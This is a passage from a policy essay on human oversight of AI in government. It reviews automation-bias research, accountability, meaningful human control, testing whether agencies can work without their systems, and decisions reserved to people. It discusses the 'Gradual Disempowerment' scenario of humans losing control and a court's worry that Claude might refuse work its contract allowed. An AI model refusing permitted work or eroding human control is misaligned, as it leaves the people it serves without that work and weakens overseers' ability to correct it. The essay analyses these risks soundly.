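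*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking details. Whether an override was a mistake, though, depends partly on what the judge was trying to achieve.

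From 2014, a program in Polish job centres used a short interview to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. It is hard to believe that such a crude method was right about more than 99% of the people it sorted, though the low override rate doesn't prove that the clerks were careless.

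In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants assessed teachers after seeing a prediction of low performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed both about equally, so the experiments found no automation bias, defined as extra deference to machines. Participants may still have deferred too much to both.

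The second experiment, with 904 people, tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. A reviewer with this bias would leave a biased program's worst errors in place. But the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. That experiment ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade.

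In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 participants chose between job applicants of different races. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they picked all groups at similar rates. When simulated recommendations, designed to resemble those of biased language models, favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

Training doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The study had no group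 without AI, so it doesn't show how they would have done on their own.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave had 1,372 people solve reasoning puzzles. In the first of three experiments, which included a group working without AI, access to an AI assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback didn't eliminate the harm from wrong advice. These figures imply that access improves accuracy overall if the assistant is right more than 37.5% of the time. Relying on it can therefore be sensible, but people who rely on it in this way are a poor safeguard against its errors.

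Neither the doctors nor the puzzle solvers were officials deciding claims. Errors in real offices are also usually rarer than errors that researchers plant, which probably makes the real ones harder to spot.

### Where human review helped

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better together than either did alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. This is a problem for sign-off, because offices usually buy software for tasks it does better than their staff, then ask those staff to find its mistakes.

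A less accurate reviewer can still help if she has information the program lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores calls about possible child neglect, and staff decide which families to investigate. A technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Staff could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records.

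Dividing work carefully between people and software can improve results, as it did in Swedish breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In a trial with about 106,000 women, software marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. The radiologists were experts who could see the same images as the software, and later tests showed whether a suspected cancer was real. A benefits office often lacks that kind of check, because it rarely finds out that it refused an eligible person who never appealed.

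Small changes in procedure also matter. Asking reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the output can reduce over-reliance, according to research that Green cites. But each case then takes about as long as it would without software, so an office might do this only for a random sample. Jacob Beck and colleagues' *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions, found that requiring people to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. That is a reason to make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. It was harder at the US housing department, where only staff who wanted to keep a rule had to write down their reasons.

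### Who answers for the signature

*Computer Says No* (2021) cites earlier research finding that people check more thoroughly when they expect to answer for a decision. This suggests that making somebody answerable also helps catch errors. But the effect depends on what the official has to answer for. If she wrongly overrides the program, she is responsible for the mistake, whereas if she wrongly agrees with it, she can say that she followed the system. Agreeing is therefore safer for her career, whatever the file contains. To change this, the office would have to review wrong approvals as critically as wrong overrides.

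Sign-off can also put the blame on the person with the least control. In 2020 police in Detroit arrested a black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had said the system would be wrong about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. The officers should have investigated further, but they hadn't chosen the system. Green argues that leaders who adopt a flawed tool without evidence that staff can oversee it should answer for the results. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the officers' position a "moral crumple zone", because that person takes the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

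Requiring a signature makes the person who signs formally answerable for the decision. Holding her answerable is fair only if she could have decided otherwise and had the means to know that she should.

### Judging the aim one case at a time

A reviewer who sees one case at a time will struggle to judge what the program is for. A Dutch tax official who opened a high-scoring application might have found good reasons to check it. But he would have needed to compare thousands of applications, including those nobody had flagged, to discover that nationality was raising the scores.

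Using a score can also change the aim of a decision without anyone deciding to change it. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and others gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. A judge who rejects a score as inaccurate may still spend the hearing on the risk it was meant to measure.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to prevent this in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, the tool at the centre of the dispute over fair risk scores. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the judge's discretion hasn't kept its influence out. The court asked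 each judge to use the score without relying on it, when it could have decided how much a predicted risk should count in sentencing or left that to the legislature.

### Meaningful human control in a benefits office

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase comes from debates about weapons that select their own targets, where campaigners wanted more than a soldier pressing a button when a light came on. Their account has two conditions:

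- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that those reasons make important.
- *Tracing*: its actions can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Suppose a law provides a benefit for people whose income has collapsed. A program rejects a cleaner's claim because she hasn't submitted last month's payslip, but her employer went bankrupt and never issued one. The program fails the tracking condition because the reason for the benefit applies to her but doesn't affect the decision. An official who may approve a claim only when it includes every document fails it too. The office could meet the condition without requiring a signature on complete claims, either by accepting bank statements or by sending every claim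 with a missing payslip to someone who can phone the applicant.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who both understands the program and is responsible for it. The caseworker has 144 seconds per case and has never seen the program's error rates. The supplier's engineer knows how it works but has no duty to the claimants. The head of the office has that duty but thinks the program just "checks eligibility". All three are involved, but none meets the condition. The office could fix this by appointing a senior official who receives the test results, has to explain them to parliament and can switch the program off.

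This theory explains why a person can sign every decision without controlling the system, and why a well-designed system can be under control even when nobody signs. It helps less when people disagree about which reasons are relevant. A program built to cut spending might respond perfectly to a finance minister's reasons and not at all to the cleaner's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be moral ones, but ministers usually believe that saving taxpayers' money is a moral reason. In a democracy, the law has to determine which reasons count. Tracking can then show whether the software follows the law, but not whether citizens had any say in it.

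### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green proposes that sign-off should not count as a safeguard until an agency shows that it works. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a report explaining why software should be involved. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, whether to use software would depend on how far it can be trusted and how much the decision requires discretion, meaning judgement about circumstances that no rule foresees.

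| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy software | Software decides most or all cases | People decide; software helps only where tests show a benefit |
| Untrustworthy software | People decide; software helps only where tests show a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it would have to test the combination, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who would use it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need city council approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they already do with regulations.

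This proposal deals with each purpose of sign-off separately. Tests show whether reviewers catch errors, the published report makes the agency's leaders answerable for choosing the tool, and elected representatives can question the software's aim before it is used. Their approval is the least certain part, because a busy council can rubber-stamp a long report as easily as a caseworker can a claim.

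The main objection is delay. At the benefits office where a program would cut wrongful refusals from 8% to 3%, each year spent on tests and hearings means another 5,000 wrongful refusals. Engin and colleagues, who take accountability seriously, also argue that a government fails the public when it declines to use a capable system that would materially improve people's lives. Green's rule also requires proof for the software that was never required of the officials it might replace.

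The last point is a good reason to test the officials on the same files, not to exempt the software. Some of the tests can be quick. An agency could mix 200 answers it knows to be wrong with 200 it knows to be right and see which ones a reviewer overturns. At 144 seconds each, this would take two working days. If the reviewer's true *h* were 40%, the test would measure it to within about seven percentage points. Several reviewers would have to take the test, since the bail judges differed so much. Reviewers might also try harder when they know they are being tested, so the agency should keep slipping known errors into their ordinary work, as airports do by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Meanwhile, the program could run on real claims without affecting them, which would show whether the promised 3% was true.

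Public approval is hard to speed up, and Togo could not have spent a year on hearings in 2020 while people went hungry. A legislature could allow an agency to use an AI system temporarily in an emergency, with the permission expiring after six months unless the agency has published its tests and won approval. But the expiry date is a real limit only if the agency still has enough staff who can do the work without the system.

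## How the power to take decisions back can be lost

Suppose 30 benefits offices each replace 100 caseworkers with the same program, and about 300 of the former caseworkers would return at short notice. If one office wants to go back to human decisions, it can hire 100 of them. If the program turns out to be faulty everywhere, the offices need 3,000 people at once, and the 300 available are enough for only three offices. The government as a whole then can't end the delegation, even though each office could truthfully have told its minister that it could do so on its own.

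Nobody would have seen this by looking at any single decision to buy the software, because every office was counting on the same reserve. The risk is larger when a government moves many functions at once, as the UAE plans to do with half of its operations.

### From needing people to not needing them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies. In condensed form, it runs:

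1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI can take over more and more of what people contribute, so this need shrinks.
3. Competition rewards the companies and states that hand over the most.
4. When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep it in the others.
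5. So people could permanently lose the power to steer their societies without any machine seizing it.

The first premise is easy to overlook because the need for people has always existed. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending now makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore mostly sell things that people want, and pay other people to make them. States have also depended on people. Rulers who needed taxpayers and soldiers had a reason to educate them and give them rights, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. *Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts this with rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and can give less attention to their citizens.

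The second premise is a prediction that AI will eventually do nearly all mental work better or more cheaply than people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. The argument depends on AI leaving people little other work to move to.

Competition can reduce human control over an economy even if no company changes its policy. Suppose companies that require human approval for major decisions grow by 2% a year, while companies that don't grow by 10%. If the cautious companies start with 90% of the market, they will have about half of it after 29 years. Governments face similar pressure from military and economic rivals.

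Under the fourth premise, market pressure and state automation are parts of one process. As companies automate jobs, the state collects less tax from wages and more from the companies' profits. It also buys their software to run its own offices. A law to slow automation would then threaten the state's income and the software its offices use, and the companies would have more money to lobby against the law. Voters might hear about the dispute mainly through AI-written news and AI assistants.

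Remedies can add to the problem. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people depend on the state while the state depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because protecting people from the economy now requires a state that serves their interests for reasons other than its dependence on them.

All of this can happen while elections continue. In the milder version of the scenario, people may be richer and safer than before, while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

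### Owners, kings and loyal machines

The economic part of the argument has drawn the most direct criticism. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems did earn wages, people could tax those wages at more than 50%. Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated, but he doesn't see why everybody would lose power.

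Defenders of the argument reply that property is worth only what a state will enforce. A worker who loses her savings today can earn more, but she could not if nobody needed her work. Owners may also keep formal authority but lose actual control. The British monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that went with it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King decides neither what it collects nor how the money is spent. The monarchy is a poor example of power being lost unnoticed, however, since Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed in 1649.

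Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI is not bad in itself. If the systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want, they might make better decisions than people do, and everyone could have one to represent their political interests. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders likewise argue on Schneier on Security that AI can help people do more if governments use it to spread power instead of concentrating it.

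This leaves open whom a system is aligned with. An AI loyal to a ministry may help it against citizens, and one loyal to a president gives him a workforce that never refuses an order. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that even perfectly loyal personal AI would not stop the competition that pushes everybody to delegate more. Kulveit and colleagues still include AI delegates and decision markets among the possible remedies, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

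Davidson thinks human elites are the greater danger. He guesses that a world in which aligned AI leaves everybody powerless, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He argues that the few people at the top would see the loss coming and could agree to prevent it. Citizens lose final authority whether a small elite keeps control or nobody does, but the distinction matters more for the choice of remedy. Breaking up ownership of AI would weaken an elite, though it could also intensify the competition that drives the scenario in which everybody loses power.

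Another weakness is that hardly anybody in the scenario resists. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that its feedback loops only speed the process up, whereas in history people have also organised against new technologies and redirected them. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect the growing power of AI companies over politics and opinion to weaken it. Neither side has shown whether resistance would be stronger than the forces working against it.

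History offers only partial tests, because no society has ever managed without its people's work. The closest cases are rentier states, which get much of their revenue from resources such as oil instead of taxes. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over time, concluded in 2011 that oil did not generally make countries less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that established institutions can survive when a state needs its taxpayers less, though Norway has always needed its people's work, including that of nurses and soldiers.

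Attempts to measure the process are at an early stage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how much spending no person supervises, and the complexity of new laws. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns their economic scenario into a flowchart that leads from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who cannot afford to live. Duvenaud calls his field's research a "beta". One project aims to build an index of how much control people are losing. Another would train language models only on text written before, say, 1950, and check how well they predict what happened next. Until such an index works, a parliament has to look for loss of control in particular offices, where it takes more familiar forms.

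### Four things that make it costly to go back

Offices that automate their work often cut staff first, because the savings on salaries are supposed to pay for the software. Canada's government replaced about 1,200 pay advisers in its departments with some 550 people at a new centre, and in 2016 it launched a pay system called Phoenix. It soon paid tens of thousands of public servants too much, too little or nothing. By then many of the people who knew the pay rules had left, and the government had to recruit hundreds more. It was still using Phoenix in 2025. Phoenix was ordinary software, and an AI system that replaced staff's judgement as well as their paperwork could be harder to undo.

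An organisation that keeps its staff can still lose their skills. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), describe an accounting firm that gave up a program for managing fixed assets and discovered that its accountants no longer knew how to do the work. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured a similar effect at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths that can turn into cancer 28% of the time before the introduction and 22% of the time afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain some of the fall. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find almost no systematic research on whether repeatedly delegating to language models weakens people's own judgement.

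An office can also become dependent on its supplier. Britain's state-owned Post Office used Horizon, accounting software built by Fujitsu. The software's faulty figures helped convict more than 900 people who ran local branches. In 2019 a High Court judge found that earlier versions of Horizon were unreliable. Six years later the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run it, because it had not managed to replace the software. Engin and colleagues add that states increasingly have to choose which foreign power's data and computing infrastructure to rely on, and that this choice often overrides concerns about accountability.

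Organisations that share a supplier also share its mistakes. Suppose a woman can apply to three charities for emergency housing, and each wrongly rejects 5% of applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly reject her is 1 in 8,000. If all three use the same program and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 20. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that such a "monoculture" can leave everyone worse off even when the shared program is more accurate than what each organisation used before.

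A third obstacle is that officials may be unable to find their records without software. Like the Amazon warehouse that Danaher describes, the British Library keeps millions of items in automated stores where software tracks each container and machines fetch it. After criminals attacked the Library's computers in October 2023, readers went months without access to much of this material. The books were undamaged, but librarians could not find them by walking along the shelves. A ministry whose files could be found only through a program would similarly lose access to records of its past decisions if that program failed.

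A person overseeing an automated system can have the power to refuse its decisions but too little time to use it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The army kept authority over the policy because it could change the rules afterwards, but a later review could not undo the deaths.

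### The Pentagon and the limits on Claude

In 2026 a dispute over military AI raised the question of who has final authority when a public body rents the tools it uses to make decisions. The AI company Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The terms ruled out using Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

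When negotiations failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) dates these orders to 27 February and notes that governments had historically reserved the label for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

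Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. She wrote that the Defense Department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but could not impose sweeping penalties for criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models running in national security systems. She noted that Hegseth, days before calling the company a risk, had proposed using emergency powers to make it supply its technology.

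On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and the contract allowed. It did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The ruling let the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using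 it in their work for the department. It did not extend to the rest of the federal government, and Lin's ruling remained in force. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The department has a serious democratic argument. Voters can replace a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss a company's board. If one supplier may forbid a lawful military use, another could forbid a benefits office to pay a group the supplier disapproves of. A limit built into a model is also harder to overrule than a contract clause, because the buyer may learn exactly where the limit lies only when the model refuses a task.

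According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic argues that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and that AI surveillance endangers civil liberties. The company had stated its limits openly, and the department could have bought from another supplier. "Any lawful purpose" is a weak safeguard if legislators wrote the law before anyone could analyse a whole population's data cheaply.

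The first premise of *Gradual Disempowerment* gives Anthropic some further support, because a limit built into software partly replaces the soldier who might refuse an order. But thousands of soldiers, drawn from the whole population, each decide whether to obey, while a few executives set a supplier's limits and could tighten or drop them for commercial reasons.

By the working definition of final authority, the government kept the most important power, because it could end the delegation and did. Anthropic could withhold its product but could not stop the department from using another supplier. Power would shift toward companies if only one could do the work, or if every capable company imposed the same limits. The terms of service would then work like a law that no legislature had passed. Power would shift further toward the government if companies became too afraid of being blacklisted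 to refuse anything. In either case, citizens' representatives would not have decided whether the army may use AI for mass surveillance. Congress can decide that, and a clear statute would leave the company and the defense secretary much less to settle between them.

### A month without the system

To find out whether it can still end a delegation, a legislature could ask whether the responsible office could do the work for a month without the system. It should decide in advance what level of service it would accept, because almost any office can claim to be running even when people face long delays.

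Suppose a program decides the 10,000 claims a benefits office receives each month, and 2,000 of them come from people who will otherwise run out of food or lose their homes. A caseworker can decide 150 claims a month by hand. If the program were switched off, the eight caseworkers the office has kept could decide 1,200 of the urgent claims, leaving 800 unanswered. Fourteen caseworkers could decide all the urgent claims while the others waited. Being able to switch the program off therefore costs about six extra salaries, which parliament can weigh against the money the program saves.

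The office has to rehearse deciding claims by hand, because a calculation on paper won't show whether caseworkers have forgotten the rules or can't read the files. If the program makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, rehearsing will lead to more wrongful refusals. If software prevents 5,000 of these a year, as in the earlier example, a full month by hand would cause about 420. A month-long rehearsal on a random 5% of claims would cause about 21, and the office could run those claims through the program afterwards to look for mistakes.

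Most organisations that have gone a month without their systems were forced to. In May 2021 a criminal attack made Ireland's health service shut down its computers across the country. Staff went back to pen and paper and hospitals cancelled many appointments, but emergency care continued. The service took four months to restore nearly all its systems. When the British Library lost its systems, it could still provide some of its collection, but not the items in its automated stores.

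By 2006 most Dutch voters used voting machines. Then campaigners showed on television that they could tamper with one, and the government withdrew the machines and decided in 2008 to return to paper ballots. The country could go back to paper largely because counting ballots by hand takes little training, so every town could find people to do it. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is a more recent case. A public account of which work slowed down or stopped would be useful to other governments that rent AI.

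Some functions can't pass the test in this form. No number of clerks could screen millions of card payments for fraud as they happen, and Togo never had a manual way of finding its poorest phone users. For these functions, a legislature could ask whether another supplier's system could take over within the month, or whether the function could stop for that long without serious harm. If the answer to both questions is no, the legislature should know that before it approves the system, while refusing is still easy.

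Testing offices one at a time would miss the problem of the 30 benefits offices, because each could pass by borrowing the same 300 people. At least some rehearsals should therefore take place in the same month at every office that uses the same supplier.

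## Reserving some decisions by law and auditing the rest

A reserved decision is one that law or principle keeps for accountable people, however capable machines are. An office may be using software for decisions that software should never make, even if it could manage without it for a month. Parliaments similarly limit human delegates when they let ministers settle the details of a tax but keep the power to create a new one. Machines may come to do most tasks better than people, so the case for reserving a decision can't depend on machines being bad at it.

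### The Non-Delegable Core

Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *The Non-Delegable Core* that some governing functions must stay under human authority, however capable the machines are, because democratic legitimacy requires it. They add that oversight becomes harder as a system performs better, because people are less able to second-guess it usefully, and that officials who always defer to the system have in effect handed over the decision.

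Engin and colleagues set out the conditions in more detail. A decision belongs to the core if it

- determines fundamental rights;
- uses the state's power to coerce;
- has irreversible consequences; or
- requires moral judgement about circumstances that nobody could fully specify in advance.

In condensed form, their argument runs:

1. A public decision is legitimate only if somebody bears responsibility for it, whom others can punish, remove or overrule.
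2. People can inspect and test software, but software cannot bear responsibility.
3. For core decisions, the people who wrote the software's rules cannot bear it either, because no rule written beforehand settles the case.
4. So a responsible person has to take part in the decision itself, and reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

The third premise is meant to rebut the claim that human-written rules are enough. Suppose a law lets the state take a child into care if there is a "serious risk of harm", and a program has to decide about a mother whose violent partner moved out last week. The legislators never considered her situation, so it would be odd to say they had decided her case. But this rebuttal applies only to the last of the four conditions. A speeding fine is coercive, yet a legislature can write the whole rule in advance and take responsibility for what the camera does.

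Engin and colleagues think the best objection is that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but reply that these qualities improve what the system does without making anyone accountable for it. After Robodebt, it took a royal commission to establish who was accountable. But a law could avoid that by naming the responsible minister at the start, and a caseworker who sits through 200 decisions a day is hardly accountable for them in a useful sense. Their argument against using a second AI system as the reviewer is stronger, because a second system lengthens a chain of responsibility that still has to end with a person.

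### A right to a human decision, or to a good machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four grounds for a general right to have a person decide one's case, and rejects them all. Accuracy doesn't support such a right, because software often makes fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. Some people object that a machine treats them as members of a group, but human officials generalise too. People may also want to take part and give their own reasons. Huq finds this ground more plausible, but still not enough. Insisting on human decisions might also restrain a powerful state. Huq sympathises with this argument, but doubts that scattered individuals, each choosing whether to use the right, could do much about concentrated power.

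He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a tool that uses sound data, meets professional standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. One of his examples shows how a preference for human judgement can do harm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was good at finding defective water pipes and had people choose where to dig instead. They found far fewer. Residents had reason to distrust anyone who called their pipes safe, since officials had earlier told them that water containing lead was safe. But each unnecessary dig delayed the replacement of a defective pipe elsewhere.

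The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq's article, suggests that the public may in time start demanding decisions by AI. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to the comparison between human and automated decisions behind such demands, arguing that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted and that this changes the decision itself. If a program uses a widow's diagnoses to assess how much home care she needs but leaves out her loneliness, its lower error rate may apply to a different question from how much care she needs.

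Huq also would not use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict, where past data are too thin, or where the decision is a moral one. In practice the last limit comes close to the fourth condition of the Non-Delegable Core, but Huq derives it from what machines could do in 2020. Language models now answer moral questions readily, so the limit needs a different basis, which is that nobody has authorised them to settle those questions for everyone else.

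### From nuclear weapons to parking permits

Using nuclear weapons meets all four conditions of the core, and governments have said that people must decide. After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House reported that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement doesn't define control or provide any way to check it. In December 2024, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

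It also leaves open how much software may do before the decision. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because it showed only five. A president with ten minutes to decide and only a program's assessment as evidence of an attack has little real authority over the launch, despite having formal authority. To reserve this decision properly, governments would have to protect the time and independent information that a person needs to say no.

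Criminal sentencing is a reserved decision on either account, though Huq would let software supply predictions to the judge. It is reserved because punishment serves purposes that often conflict, such as deterrence, desert and mercy. The same reason counts against some rules written by people, such as a mandatory ten-year sentence, which stops the judge from responding to circumstances the legislature didn't foresee, much as a program would. Judges differ in severity, which is unfair to defendants who get a harsh one, but guidelines that a judge may depart from can reduce the differences.

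Declaring an emergency may let a government impose curfews or detain people without the usual safeguards. The technical limits Huq describes for decisions about individuals also apply here, since there are few past emergencies to learn from and no agreed measure of when one begins. A machine can often start the practical response, for example by closing a flood barrier without human approval, but suspending the right to assemble is a political judgement that governments find hard to reverse. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times before it ended two years later.

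Renewing a parking permit meets none of the conditions, so the council can leave it to software, but somebody still has to answer for the program. If it refuses everyone in one housing block because their postcode is missing from a database, the pattern matters even though each refusal is minor. Engin and colleagues extend their core to patterns that damage a community's ability to inform and govern itself, as when millions of small decisions about online content narrow what citizens can read. They want a body that watches for such patterns and has the power to correct them. A parking office needs a similar check on a smaller scale.

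### Where to draw the line

Every public decision needs an answerable person, so that need can't determine which decisions the law should reserve for people. High stakes can't determine it either. Nuclear reactors shut themselves down when instruments detect danger, and making them wait for an operator would be reckless. Irreversibility fails as a test for a similar reason. An automatic train brake may save a life or fail to, and neither result can be undone. In both cases people agree on the aim, and the machine is faster.

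A conflict of values that the law has left open is a better sign that people should decide, though some of these conflicts are minor. A council could let software choose between shade and open lawn in a park, and replant if residents hated the result. The case for reserving a decision seems strongest when it settles an open conflict of values and the community couldn't undo the result without unacceptable harm or expense. Decisions about sentencing, emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons meet both conditions, unlike decisions about parking permits. A legislature can also remove the need to reserve a decision by resolving the conflict itself in a rule precise enough for software to apply.

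This test reserves fewer decisions than Engin and colleagues do, since they count a single welfare determination as part of the core. At the benefits office whose software makes fewer mistakes than its staff, reserving every claim for staff would deny 5,000 eligible people their money each year. One compromise is to let software approve claims but never refuse them. For some visitor visas, Canada's immigration department lets software approve part of a routine application, but only an officer can refuse one.

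A list of decisions reserved for people can also protect bad human work. Judges and caseworkers have an interest in calling their own jobs irreplaceable, so they shouldn't write the list. A legislature could require regular tests of how well people make the reserved decisions. Poor results would be a reason to give those people more time, better evidence or a second opinion, even where the results would not justify handing the decision to a machine.

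### Agencies that know more than their overseers

Decisions not on the reserved list still need supervision, and American law has long dealt with delegates who know more than their supervisors. Caputo traces the modern problem to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. New technology calls for expert agencies, but their expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and citizens to follow. He calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Justice John Paul Stevens once described deferring to agencies for this reason: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

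Courts have mostly checked procedure instead. Each procedural requirement was sensible, but together they led agencies to write with the next lawsuit in mind. Changing one number in the American air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, with 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. This process probably helped few citizens understand the decision.

The Supreme Court has tried to restore accountability by moving power to institutions that people can identify. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ended the rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo agrees that accountability has eroded, but thinks these rulings restore it in a way that makes agencies less capable. He would rather use AI to make complicated decisions easier to check.

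How far that can work depends on the decision. Benefit claims are numerous and follow fairly clear rules, so auditors can sample them and estimate error rates. For technical rules such as air standards, AI could summarise the evidence in language that outsiders understand. For choices between conflicting values, Caputo wants AI to set out the alternatives and leave the decision to people, because anything more risks values laundering.

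In his earlier paper, on using AI to help regulate AI, Caputo draws lessons from the same body of law, whose existence shows that a legislature can use experts without surrendering to them. Congress must give an agency a principle to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo would put similar limits on AI, and suggests keeping people in charge of critical risk thresholds and autonomous military AI. Public comments bring in knowledge that experts lack, so an AI system that makes rules should have to respond to those comments. But relying on experts is often right, because Congress would no longer function as a representative legislature if it did all its agencies' work.

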